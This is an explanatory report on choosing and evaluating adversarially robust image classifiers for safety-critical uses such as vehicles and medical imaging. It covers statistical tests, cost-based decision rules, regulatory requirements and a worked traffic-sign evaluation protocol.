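The order of two models can also depend on which others are in the list. Suppose model A leads B by 10 points of accuracy and B leads A by 0.1 in robustness. If the standard deviations are 5 points and 0.1, A's lead is two standard deviations and B's is one, so A ranks higher. Adding some very inaccurate models might raise the standard deviation of accuracy to 20 points while leaving that of robustness the same. A's lead is then only half a standard deviation, and B moves ahead.

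QUBA measures robustness to attacks with Hesse and colleagues' ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy, which can rank the worse model higher. In the table of 21 models, Singh's ConvNeXt-S has 75.0% clean accuracy and 53.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, a ratio of 71.5%. Rodríguez-Muñoz's Swin-L has 79.6% and 55.5%, a ratio of 69.7%. ConvNeXt-S therefore ranks higher, even though Swin-L classifies more images correctly both with and without an attack.

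QUBA counts clean accuracy separately, which partly corrects for this, but how much depends on the weights. Talluri's security score has a related problem. It adds 0.4 times clean accuracy, 0.4 times the share of attacks that fail and 0.2 times certified accuracy. Assuming no certified accuracy, a model with 95% clean accuracy that fails under every attack scores 0.38, the same as a model with 60% clean accuracy that withstands 35% of attacks. An evaluator can avoid such trade-offs by first setting a minimum for each quality that affects safety, then using a combined score only to compare the models that meet every minimum.

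### Estimating robustness without an attack

AutoAttack can take hours for one large model, so a faster method is appealing for ranking a long list. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA). It is based on the hypothesis that a robust model's output is most sensitive along the visible outlines in an image, while a less robust model's sensitivity is scattered.

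The evaluator needs only a few ordinary photographs, which do not have to be labelled or come from the model's task. For each photograph, the method takes these steps:

1. Run the model and treat its own prediction as the label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value, and keep mainly its signs.
3. Smooth the photograph and the gradient map, and mark the strongest edges in each.
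4. Measure how much the two sets of edges overlap.

The Dice score, one of the overlap measures, is twice the number of shared edge pixels divided by the total number of edge pixels in the two maps. If each map has 1,000 edge pixels and they share 300, the score is 0.3. A model's SGA score is the average over the photographs.

Wang and colleagues compared SGA's scores for 38 models with rankings from 50-step PGD. With ten photographs and no prior knowledge of any model's robustness, SGA put 83.7% of pairs in the same order as PGD, where guessing would get 50%. For 14 ImageNet classifiers trained against ℓ∞ attacks, its order matched PGD's on about 87% of pairs and AutoAttack's on about 89%. Scoring all 14 took 18 seconds on one graphics processor, while AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours for a single large model on 1,000 images.

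Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so 87% agreement leaves about 12 pairs in the wrong order. The reference PGD ranking also ignored differences in clean accuracy, because Wang and colleagues attacked only images that every model in the group had classified correctly. A high SGA score is therefore weak evidence of how many images a model classifies correctly.

Some of the errors are large. In a group of seven vision-language models, PGD ranked one model first, while SGA usually ranked it fifth. A buyer who tested only the top four by SGA would usually have discarded that model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two methods may measure different aspects of robustness, but it is safer to treat the fifth place as an error until someone shows that it reflects a real weakness. SGA was also less consistent for ViT and XCiT Transformers, whose gradients tend to break up into patches.

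The method's settings can be combined in 4,608 ways. When the researchers chose the best combination for each group after looking at the PGD ranking, agreement rose to 97.8%. This figure does not show what a user can expect, because with so many combinations and as few as five models in a group, some would fit well by luck. The researchers tested the underlying idea more directly by shuffling the positions of the gradient values. Agreement fell from 83.7% to 62.1%, so the layout of the gradient carries much of the information.

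Other quick estimates did worse in the same tests. CLEVER estimates the distance to the decision boundary from how fast the scores can change nearby. It agreed with PGD on 81.3% of pairs of classifiers, but only 43.0% of pairs of models that answer questions about images. A single FGSM step on the ten photographs agreed on 47.8% of pairs overall, no better than chance.

Talluri promotes another estimate, the Robustness Diagnostic Index, which compares the distance between classes in the network's last internal layer with the spread within each class. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 models from a leaderboard of robust models, it took about 12 seconds per model, compared with 360 for AutoAttack. The published values ranked 42 of 45 pairs correctly, and the three errors were between models less than 0.6 points apart. The test included no standard models, which can also have tight, well-separated classes,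 so the index might rate one highly. Talluri also notes that the index's usefulness for Transformers is unknown.

Attack-free estimates are useful for deciding which models to attack first, but they are weak grounds for rejecting a model and no grounds for accepting one. A developer who knows the formula could also train a model to score well. Wang and colleagues argue that this might make the model more robust too, but they did not test it.

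A short attack gives firmer grounds for rejecting a model than for accepting one. Scionis and colleagues compared a new candidate after 4,000 passes per image with an established model after 12,000. The candidate's curve was lower at every budget, and running the remaining attacks could only lower it further, so the evaluator could reject the candidate after a third of the passes. But a candidate that looks good after 4,000 passes may still fail after more.

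### Sampling error and paired tests

Even a perfect attack gives an uncertain figure if the test set is small. For a robust accuracy r measured on n independent images, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √( r × (1 − r) ÷ n )

An accuracy of 62% under attack, measured on 1,000 images, has a margin of error of 3.0 points either way, giving a range of 59% to 65%. Testing 4,000 images would halve the margin. The margin covers only the choice of images, not differences between training runs or errors that the attack missed, which make the true figure lower. Reznik and colleagues had only one trained copy of each model, so their table cannot show how much a second copy would differ.

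Overlapping margins do not mean that two models are equally good. When both face the same images, some images are hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out in a direct comparison. Only the images on which exactly one model is right reveal a difference. McNemar's test uses these discordant images. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacked images, A alone is right on 60 and B alone is right on 40:

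z = (60 − 40) ÷ √(60 + 40) = 2.0

A value above 1.96 is conventionally significant at the 5% level. The exact version of the test gives a 5.7% chance that 100 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40, so the result is borderline. A's lead is 2.0 points, with a margin of error of just under 2.0 points.

If the evaluator wrongly treated the results as coming from separate sets of images, with A at 62% and B at 60%, the margin on the difference would be 4.3 points and the lead would look like noise. How often the models disagree matters as much as the size of the lead. If A alone were right on 25 images and B alone on 5, the lead would still be 2.0 points, but chance would produce a split that uneven only about three times in 10,000. If the counts were 310 and 290, the lead would be the same, but chance would produce such a split about 40% of the time.

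This makes the Pareto filter look less decisive. Liu's Swin-L beats Rodríguez-Muñoz's by 0.1 points of clean accuracy, which is one image out of 1,000. Liu's model also beats Xu's Swin-L by nine images under AutoAttack, but that lead would be significant only if the two models' results differed on 17 images or fewer, which is unlikely for models trained differently. Xu's model should therefore stay on the list until a larger test separates the two. Mo's Swin-B can be dropped because it trails XCiT-M12 by 82 images, a difference that would be significant however the two models' errors overlapped.

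An evaluator can estimate how many images a test needs. If two models disagree on about 10% of images, detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% probability takes about 2,000 images. This estimate assumes the images are independent. A thousand frames from one drive, or a hundred slices from one patient's scan, contain far less information than the same number from separate drives or patients, so the evaluator should compare the models drive by drive or patient by patient.

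Comparing many models makes false differences more likely. Twenty-one models form 210 pairs, and if all were equally robust, about ten pairs would still look different at the 5% level. The top score also tends to be too high, because it often belongs to a model whose score was raised by the chance selection of test images. If 21 models all had a true robust accuracy of 60% and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 63% on average on a test of 1,000 images. The bias is smaller when the models share the same images, but the finalists should still be tested on new images that were not used to choose them.

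## Choosing between a more accurate and a more robust model

Pareto filtering often leaves two finalists, one more accurate on ordinary images and one more robust. Bunzel compares the clean accuracy a buyer gives up with an insurance premium, where losing 2 points may be acceptable but losing 10 may make the model unusable. The more robust model makes more errors on ordinary images and helps only on images that someone attacks, so the choice also depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do.

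### The break-even rule

Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker alters, and let an error on an altered input cost k times as much as an ordinary error. If an ordinary error costs 1, a model's average cost per input is:

cost = (1 − q) × (1 − clean accuracy) + q × k × (1 − robust accuracy)

Switching from the standard model to the robust one raises the first term by (1 − q) times the clean accuracy lost. It lowers the second by q × k times the robust accuracy gained. The robust model is therefore cheaper when:

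q ÷ (1 − q) > clean accuracy lost ÷ (k × robust accuracy gained)

For example, Bunzel lists a robust ImageNet model, MeanSparse Swin-L, with 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. Suppose the alternative is a standard model with 87.0% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. Choosing the robust model would lower clean accuracy by 8.2 points and raise accuracy under attack by 62.1 points, a ratio of 0.132. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when attackers alter more than 11.7% of inputs. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful, the break-even share falls to 0.13%, or about one input in 760.

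Suppose attackers alter 1,000 of every million inputs and k = 100, so each error under attack counts as much as 100 ordinary errors. The standard model makes 129,870 ordinary errors and 1,000 errors under attack, for a weighted total of 229,870. The robust model makes 211,788 ordinary errors and 379 errors under attack, for a weighted total of 249,688, so the standard model is still slightly better. If attackers alter 2,000 inputs per million, the robust model is better, with a total of 287,376 against 329,740 for the standard model.

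The break-even share depends on the 87.0% accuracy assumed for the standard model. At k = 1, the share would fall from 11.7% to 6.5% if we instead used 83.1%, the median of Bunzel's same-architecture references for ImageNet. It would rise to 16.4% if we used the best standard model's 91.0%.

The 62.1% may be too high. MeanSparse modifies a network that has already had adversarial training, and on CIFAR-10 it seemed to raise the most robust network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But RobustBench lists a stronger attack that cut the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original's. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists the modified network at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the stronger attack, against 42.66% for the original. If the ImageNet model also lost 3 points, the break-even share would rise only to 12.2%. Uncertainty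 about k matters far more, because estimates of k can easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

Buyers should measure the gain in robust accuracy under the attack they expect. Against an attacker without access to the model, a standard model might keep 40% accuracy and a robust one 75%. The gain would then be 35 points instead of 62.1, and the break-even share at k = 1 would be 19%.

The rule also applies to a choice between two robust models. In the figures from Reznik and colleagues, Xu's Swin-L scores 0.6 points lower than Rodríguez-Muñoz's on clean accuracy and 5.9 points higher on robust accuracy. At k = 100, Xu's is better if attackers alter more than 0.10% of inputs. But the difference in clean accuracy is only six images out of 1,000, so the true break-even share could be well above or below 0.10%.

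### Why q is hard to estimate

For fog or motion blur, an operator can measure how often the problem occurs and expect a similar rate next year. Attackers choose when to act, so a year without attacks is weak evidence about the next one. If someone publishes a working attack, the attack rate q can rise suddenly for every vehicle that uses the same model.

Attacks can also be a serious danger when q is low. A car that records 30 frames a second for 1,000 hours produces 108 million frames. An altered stop sign that stays in view for four seconds affects 120 of them, or one in 900,000. At that rate, the robust model in the example is worth its loss of clean accuracy only if an error under attack does about 119,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That ratio could be reasonable, since most single-frame errors do no harm and these 120 frames could lead to a crash. The ratio k is easier to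 judge per encounter, such as one approach to a stop sign, with q as the share of encounters that involve tampering.

The choice of model can itself change q. If small pixel changes are no longer worth the effort against a robust model, some attackers will give up and others will switch to stickers or misleading text, against which the model's advantage may be small. A buyer should therefore work out the break-even share first and then check whether every plausible value of q lies on the same side of it. If so, the buyer can apply the rule without a precise estimate. If not, a single best guess for q would hide the fact that different plausible values favor different models.

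### Weighting errors by harm

Average accuracy counts every error equally, so confusing two breeds of dog lowers a model's ImageNet score as much as any other mistake. The table below splits the models' results from the worked example into two invented classes. The class figures still average to 87.0%, 78.8% and 62.1%, and the standard model gets every attacked image wrong.

| Class | Share of images | Harm of an error | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, robust | Robust accuracy, robust model |
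|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 10% | 50 | 87.0% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| Everything else | 90% | 1 | 87.0% | 80.9% | 64.0% |

Clean accuracy falls by 8.2 points on average, but by 27 points on pedestrians. Multiplying each class's change in accuracy by its share of images and its harm, then adding the results, includes harm in the break-even rule. The weighted loss in clean accuracy is 0.1 × 50 × 27.0 + 0.9 × 1 × 6.1 = 140.5, and the weighted gain in robust accuracy is 282.6. The break-even share at k = 1 therefore rises from 11.7% to 33%.

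That calculation assumes that attackers pick images at random. If they alter only images of pedestrians, the robust accuracy gained is 50 × 45.0 = 2,250, and the break-even share falls to 5.9%. The buyer therefore needs the clean and robust accuracy for each class that matters, and an estimate of which classes an attacker would target. The harm can also depend on which wrong label the model assigns, since mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is usually less dangerous than mistaking one for empty road.

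### Expected cost, minimum levels and the worst case

The break-even rule minimizes expected cost, which is a reasonable goal when errors are frequent, individually small and reversible, and when someone can estimate q from records. For example, an insurer that audits a random sample of claims can count how many contain altered images. Minimizing expected cost is harder to defend when one error can kill someone, because enough small savings can always outweigh a death in the total.

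Fixed minimum levels prevent this kind of trade. A buyer might require at least 85% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, and compare costs only among the models that meet both. This approach needs no estimate of q and makes sense when the people at risk don't benefit from the savings. But someone has to justify the minimums, and a tiny difference in accuracy can decide whether a model qualifies. A model that scores 50.1% on 1,000 images could easily have a true robust accuracy of 48%, so the lower end of the margin of error should be above the minimum.

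A buyer can also compare the candidates' worst cases, assuming that an attack will come whenever it does the most damage. This is defensible when a capable attacker has a strong motive and a single success would be catastrophic. Taken literally, though, it would absurdly rank a model with 50% clean and 1% robust accuracy above the standard model with 87% and 0%, because the first is slightly more accurate when every input is attacked.

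Minimizing the largest regret avoids that result. Regret is the difference between a choice's loss and the loss of the best choice in the same situation. If no input is attacked, the 50% model's loss per input is 0.37 higher than the standard model's. If every input is attacked, the standard model's loss is higher by 0.01 × k. Under this rule, the 50% model is therefore better than the standard model only if k is above 37, while the robust Swin-L is better than the standard model whenever k is above 0.13.

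Different rules can select different models from the same figures. With q = 0.1% and k = 10, the standard model from the worked example has the lower expected cost (0.140 against 0.216). The robust Swin-L has the better worst case. Neither model meets both minimums, 85% and 50%.

### When no candidate is good enough

The best model in a ranking can still be too dangerous to use. The robust Swin-L gets 212 of every 1,000 ordinary images wrong and at least 379 of every 1,000 attacked ones. Those error rates would be unacceptable in a system that has to recognize a hazard from a single image, even if the alternative is worse.

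One safeguard is to compare the models with the current way of doing the job. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1, each reading by a radiologist adds a loss of 0.05, and 3% of the readings are wrong. The average loss is then 0.08 per scan, compared with 0.13 for the standard model in the example, even without attacks. On these figures, the clinic should keep the radiologist and reject both models.

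Changing the system may also help more than changing the model. With k = 100 and attackers altering 0.2% of scans, the robust model has the lower cost, at 0.287 per scan. If a file-integrity check catches 99% of the alterations, the standard model has the lower cost, at 0.132 per scan, ignoring the cost of replacing the rejected files. A vehicle operator could instead restrict the system to low speeds, where a late correction is still possible. If none of these changes reduces the risk enough, none of the models should be deployed.

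### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, run a standard and a robust classifier on the same image and combine their probabilities for each class:

mixed probability = (1 − α) × standard model's probability + α × robust model's probability

The weight α lies between 0.5 and 1. Before mixing, the method gives the standard model's chosen class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The method then picks the robust model's answer if the robust model gives it a probability more than (1 − α) ÷ α above the one it gives the standard model's choice. At α = 0.8, that margin is 0.25.

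Suppose a system averages the two models' probabilities, with a weight of 0.8 on the robust model and 0.2 on the standard model, and the standard model always gives its answer a probability of 1. On an ordinary photograph of a dog, the standard model correctly answers "dog", but the robust model gives "wolf" 0.45 and "dog" 0.35. The robust model's margin of 0.10 is small enough for the standard model to correct the error, and "dog" wins by 0.48 to 0.36. Suppose an attacker then makes the standard model answer "cat", while the robust model still gives "dog" 0.70 and "cat" 0.10. This margin of 0.60 is too large for the standard model to overturn, so "dog" wins by 0.56 to 0.28.

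Mixing works because robust models are usually much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS strengthens this tendency, without retraining either network, by using a formula that shrinks small margins and widens large ones. To choose the formula's three settings and α, Bai and colleagues attack the robust model on a small set of images, then try 512 combinations of the settings. The attack on 1,000 ImageNet images took about 2.8 hours on one graphics processor, and trying the combinations takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

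On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists MixedNUTS with 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% accuracy under the strongest known attack. The table compares the mixed models with single robust models. The single model is the better choice when the share of attacked inputs is above the break-even point.

| Dataset | Single robust model | Clean accuracy gained by mixing (points) | Robust accuracy lost (points) | Break-even q at k = 100 |
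|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | most robust on the leaderboard | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | best when Bai and colleagues published | 7.9 | 0.9 | 8.3% |
| ImageNet | MeanSparse Swin-L | 2.7 | 3.6 | 0.73% |

The case for mixing models is strong on CIFAR-100 but much weaker on the other two datasets. The CIFAR-10 comparison also puts MixedNUTS at a disadvantage, because the single model is newer and more robust than the robust model in the mixture.

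If the standard model already gives the wrong label, which is easy to arrange, an attacker only has to shrink the robust model's margin below the threshold, not change its answer. Setting the standard model's probabilities to 0 and 1 also removes its gradient, so AutoAttack alone isn't a sufficient test. Bai and colleagues designed adaptive attacks to address this, and the best of them lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 70.08% to 69.71%. But RobustBench's figure comes from the designers' own evaluation, and MeanSparse also looked better before it was tested with a stronger attack. A buyer should commission an independent attack on the whole mixture and check that the robust model is confident mainly when it is right on the buyer's own images. Running two networks also takes more time and power, which matters in a vehicle.

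### Letting the model abstain

A selective classifier answers only when its uncertainty is below a set threshold, and otherwise passes the image to a person or a backup system. The threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than passing the image on. If a wrong answer is 200 times as bad, the model should abstain whenever the chance of an error is above 0.5%. This works only if the uncertainty estimate is still reliable under attack.

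Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested this with six existing kinds of adversarial training and one of their own. They trained two network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with four ways of varying the training images and three random seeds. Their main score, AUGRC, is the share of images that a model answers wrongly without abstaining, averaged over all abstention thresholds, so a lower score is better.

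Greater robustness did not always bring better abstention. On CIFAR-10, IKL-AT had higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, averaged over clean and attacked images (69.90% against 68.05%), but a slightly worse AUGRC (8.00 against 7.85). Making fewer errors should make a low AUGRC easier to achieve, so IKL-AT must have been worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Sournac and colleagues say that this weakness appears under attack even with the simplest variation of the training images, but their results contradict this. In that setting, the two most robust existing methods also had the lowest AUGRC under attack, with 11.27 for IKL-AT and 12.32 for ordinary adversarial training. On clean images, IKL-AT had a worse AUGRC than ordinary adversarial training (3.48 against 2.79), although both were about 85% accurate. A buyer who plans to use abstention should therefore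 test it on both clean and attacked images.

The share of images a model can answer under attack is a more practical measure. At a 5% risk of error under AutoAttack, three of the stronger existing methods could answer only 26%, 23% and 18% of the images. A hospital with similar results would have to have its staff read 74% to 82% of attacked scans, or accept a higher risk.

Sournac and colleagues propose EV-AT, which makes the network output an amount of evidence for each class. With evidence of 8, 1 and 0 for three classes, the method adds 1 to each and divides by the total of 12, giving probabilities of 75%, 17% and 8%. With no evidence, each class gets a third, and the model would normally abstain. During training, an attack searches for the change to each image that shifts the evidence most, and the network learns to keep that shift small. Averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images,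 EV-AT had 71.84% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.52, compared with 70.29% and 7.68 for the best existing method.

These results are promising, but they come from small images, and the main tests used attacks that try to change the label. An attacker who knows the threshold would look for a wrong answer that the model gives confidently. An attacker could also make the model abstain on everything, which might leave a clinic with too many scans to review or make a car stop repeatedly in traffic. The backup therefore needs enough capacity and must itself be safe.

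### Adding a detector

A detector lets a buyer keep the standard model and reject images that look altered. Assuming the system handles rejected images safely, the detector must catch more than 62.1% of attacks to leave fewer errors under attack than the robust Swin-L. That rate has to be measured on adaptive attacks.

False alarms can be a problem even if the detector works well. Suppose it catches 90% of altered images and wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary ones, and attackers alter 0.1% of inputs. Out of a million images, it rejects 900 altered ones and 9,990 ordinary ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real, and staff may start to ignore them. The 9,990 false alarms are still far fewer than the roughly 82,000 extra errors the robust model would make on ordinary images, so a detector that withstands adaptive attacks could be the better choice.

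### Using a second kind of sensor

A radar does not depend on the pixels that an attacker changes. Suppose a car brakes when either its camera or its radar reports an obstacle, the radar misses 5% of obstacles, and the two sensors' errors are independent. For the camera, the table uses the ImageNet error rates from the worked example, although ImageNet does not measure obstacle detection.

| System | Missed on ordinary images | Missed under a camera attack |
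|---|---|---|
| Standard model alone | 13.0% | 100% |
| Robust model alone | 21.2% | 37.9% |
| Standard model and radar | 0.65% | 5.0% |
| Robust model and radar | 1.06% | 1.9% |

The standard model with a radar misses far fewer obstacles than the robust model alone, with or without an attack. The radar divides the errors of either camera model by 20 in both cases, so the break-even share for the two models stays the same. Choosing the wrong model then causes one-twentieth as many extra errors.

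The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the sensors fail independently. If 2% of situations defeat both sensors at once, the standard model with a radar misses 2.6% of obstacles on ordinary images, four times as many as the table shows. Two cameras are especially likely to fail together, as they do when a repeating pattern fools a stereo system. The risk from attacks also depends on how the system combines the sensors. If it brakes when either one reports an obstacle, an attacker can cause a sudden stop by fooling the more vulnerable sensor. If it waits for both to agree, an attacker can hide an obstacle by fooling either one. A buyer should therefore test attacks on the combined system, including attacks on both sensors at once.

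Some tasks have no suitable second sensor. Radar can detect a stop sign's metal plate but cannot read the sign, so the independent check would have to be a map, which may not show temporary signs. A biopsy could check the model's assessment of a suspicious skin lesion, but a clinic cannot do one for every photograph. If the clinic does biopsies only when the model reports a possible cancer, the biopsies will reveal the model's false alarms but not the cancers it misses.

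## An evaluation protocol for safety-critical use

The main rules and standards for vision models in cars, aircraft and medical devices require an appropriate level of robustness, a documented process, or both, but none sets a minimum robust accuracy. The organization that releases a system must therefore choose and defend its own limits, and it should do so before anyone sees a test result.

### What European law requires

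Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. High-risk systems include the safety components of many regulated products. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The article gives no figure for an appropriate level. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but doesn't name any.

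Researchers often use "robustness" for two things that Article 15 of the EU AI Act separates. Its robustness paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would include fog or a dirty lens. Adversarial examples come under cybersecurity, where the article calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". Good results on corrupted images are therefore not evidence of meeting the cybersecurity duty. Providers can also comply by means other than a robust classifier, since detection counts as a measure against adversarial examples and the article accepts backup plans as a means to robustness. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those used in machine-learning research.

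*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because standards and national authorities were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), medical devices fall under the later date, and both dates hold even if the standards are still unfinished.

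Article 15 will not apply directly to cars and aircraft on either date, because they belong to Section B of Annex I, where only a few other articles of the Act apply. Instead, when the EU writes rules under the laws for those products, it must take the Act's requirements into account, which is weaker than adopting them. The Omnibus added this duty to seven articles of the civil aviation regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B, but for machinery the Commission must write rules that reflect the Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028.

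Medical devices are in Section A, so Article 15 will apply to them directly, though perhaps not in full. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where laws in Section A already give equal or better protection, so that the Act's requirements can be limited there. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee also wants to remove overlapping requirements for medical devices that use AI, but its position is not law.

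### Standards and guidance

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in general. Part 1, a technical report from ISO (2021), gives background on existing assessment methods. Part 2, from ISO (2023), explains how to choose and apply formal methods, meaning proofs like those behind certified accuracy. ISO organizes it around four properties: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Stability, for example, concerns whether the output stays the same while the input varies within a range the user specifies. Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO circulated a draft in December 2025 and has since moved the final draft to the approval stage, so a supplier who claims to follow Part 3 should say which version.

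For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is a voluntary specification that covers how to derive safety requirements for an AI component and build a documented argument that the component meets them. UN Regulation No. 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, including EU countries. It requires manufacturers to run a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks for each vehicle type, test its protections, and report on their monitoring at least once a year. Approval means that an authority accepted this process and the evidence for the vehicle, but it does not establish how many signs the camera reads correctly under a particular attack.

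Guidance for aviation and medical devices is less binding. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist or work with a person. Under it, applicants define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that its behaviour is stable and robust there. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes model evasion (adversarial examples) among the threats manufacturers should consider. NIST AI 100-2, a voluntary taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives teams shared terms for describing an attacker's goals and access.

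Talluri's testing software maps its results to the EU AI Act and NIST's risk management framework. Such a mapping can show which provision a test relates to, but not whether a score is high enough, because the provisions contain no threshold.

### The steps in order

The table lists ten steps in the order a team should take them. If a step shows a sign of failure, the team should fix it before relying on any later step.

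| Step | Output | Sign that the step has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the hazards, threat models and limits | a dated list with a reason for each limit | a limit changes after results arrive |
| 2. Choose the candidates | a list that includes a standard model of the same architecture | nobody can tell what adversarial training cost |
| 3. Measure clean accuracy | accuracy for each class on the application's own data | a dangerous class has too few images to judge |
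| 4. Screen | a shorter list, with the reason for each rejection | a rejection rests only on an attack-free estimate |
| 5. Run full attacks and checks | worst-case accuracy, with saved results for each image | a query-only attack beats the gradient attacks |
| 6. Test physically and in the closed loop | missed signs, late braking and false stops | the tests use one view, one patch or one time of day |
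| 7. Commission an independent adaptive attack | the best attack found, with the access and effort it took | the attackers did not know about part of the system |
| 8. Decide and record residual risk | release, restricted release or rejection, with a named owner | the record lists only the tests that the system passed |
| 9. Monitor | alarms, inspections and an incident log | every alarm depends on the model under attack |
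| 10. Retest after changes | new results for the changed system | the installed version has no results of its own |

### Setting limits for a traffic-sign reader

A hypothetical company wants a sign classifier for delivery vans that drive at up to 50 km/h. The hazard is that a van fails to stop at a stop sign. The threat models cover an attacker who sticks a printed patch on the sign and an attacker with access to the van's network who alters each pixel value by up to 4/255. The company requires at least 96.5% clean accuracy, at least 70% worst-case accuracy across the pixel attacks, and no more than 5% of stop signs missed in the patch test.

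The company derives the 5% limit by assuming that at most one stop sign in 10,000 has a patch on it and accepting up to five missed signs per million approaches from this cause. At that rate, a million approaches would include 100 patched signs, of which the classifier may miss five. If patches turned out to be ten times as common, the same classifier would miss 50 signs per million approaches, so the written record needs to show the assumption next to the limit.

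The two accuracy minimums are harder to derive, because a van sees each sign in many frames and one wrong frame may not matter. The company can replay recorded approaches, replace a growing share of the correct labels with wrong ones, and find the share at which the van starts to brake too late. Some of the wrong labels should fall in long runs of consecutive frames, since a patch that fools the classifier in one frame may well fool it in the next.

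The plan should also fix the attack software, the number of steps and restarts, the image size and the choice of test images. *VCR-Bench* (2026) argues that reported robustness can reflect such choices as much as the model itself, and offers a benchmark for video classifiers in response. The company also decides that a candidate passes only if its whole 95% margin of error lies on the right side of the limit.

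### Measuring the three candidates

Candidate A is a standard model. Candidates B and C have the same architecture but were trained on attacked versions of A's training images, with a larger perturbation budget for C.

| Candidate | Training | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Meets 96.5% clean | Meets 70% worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | standard | 98.9% | 3% | yes | no |
| B | adversarial | 96.8% | 71% | yes | yes |
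| C | adversarial, larger budget | 95.1% | 78% | no | yes |

Including A shows that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on this task by 2.1 points for B and 3.8 for C. Without A, the company might blame the architecture or the photographs for B's errors. No candidate beats another on both measures, so Pareto filtering would keep all three, but only B meets both minimums.

B passes by so little that the result depends on the size of the test. On 1,000 images, the margin of error for its clean accuracy would be 1.1 points, and the true figure could easily be below the 96.5% minimum. On 20,000 images, the margin is 0.24 points and the lower end of the range is 96.56%, just above the minimum. For worst-case accuracy, 10,000 images give a margin of 0.9 points and a lower end of 70.1%. With a smaller test, it would have been unclear whether B passes, but A would still have failed.

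Overall accuracy can also hide failures on the class that matters most. If only 200 of the 20,000 images show stop signs, a model that misclassified every one could still score 99.0%. The company therefore adds 2,000 photographs of stop signs and sets a separate minimum accuracy of 99% for them. Model B classifies 1,990 correctly, or 99.5%, with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points.

The photographs should come from the van's own camera, on the roads and in the seasons where it will drive. They should also show signs that are absent from the training images, because two pictures of the same sign taken a second apart are nearly identical. A hospital should likewise use scans from its own machines and patients. Gupta and Passerone (2025) note in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* that medical datasets vary with the patient population, the imaging protocol and the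 equipment. A result from another hospital may therefore not carry over.

Screening saves time on candidates that are bound to fail. A short gradient attack reduces A's accuracy to the 3% shown in the table, so the company can reject A without running the remaining attacks. The company keeps A as a reference for the physical tests. B and C go through the full attacks and the checks for gradient masking.

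### Physical and closed-loop tests

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes several attacks on sign recognition that use light instead of stickers. In one, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier labeled it as 80 km/h. Another uses retroreflective patches that work only at night, when the car's own headlights shine on them, so tests run only in daylight would miss them.

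Patch tests also have to vary the viewpoint. *AdvScene* (2026) tested a patch designed from one view of a real scene by rendering a reconstruction of the scene, with the patch unchanged, under many other viewing conditions. The patch often worked less well from these views than from the original one. Two detectors also differed in which changes of view affected them, so the hardest views for one candidate may not be the hardest for another. An attacker can also design a patch for many views at once, so one patch's failure from the side is weak evidence that every patch will fail there.

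Simulation makes it easy to repeat an approach hundreds of times, but it can exaggerate an attack. *ALLUDE* (2026) explains that some simulators draw a coloured placeholder and insert the patch afterwards. An error of only a couple of pixels can make the patch look very different from one frame to the next, which makes the attack seem stronger than it is. Underestimating a model's robustness is safer than overestimating it, but could still lead a company to reject the better candidate. The team can check for this error by filming a few of the same approaches on a test track.

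The company counts results by approach rather than by frame because its limit is on missed signs. A van at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres during a half-second delay and needs another 24 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². A stop sign therefore counts as missed if the system has not recognized it by the time the van is 31 metres away.

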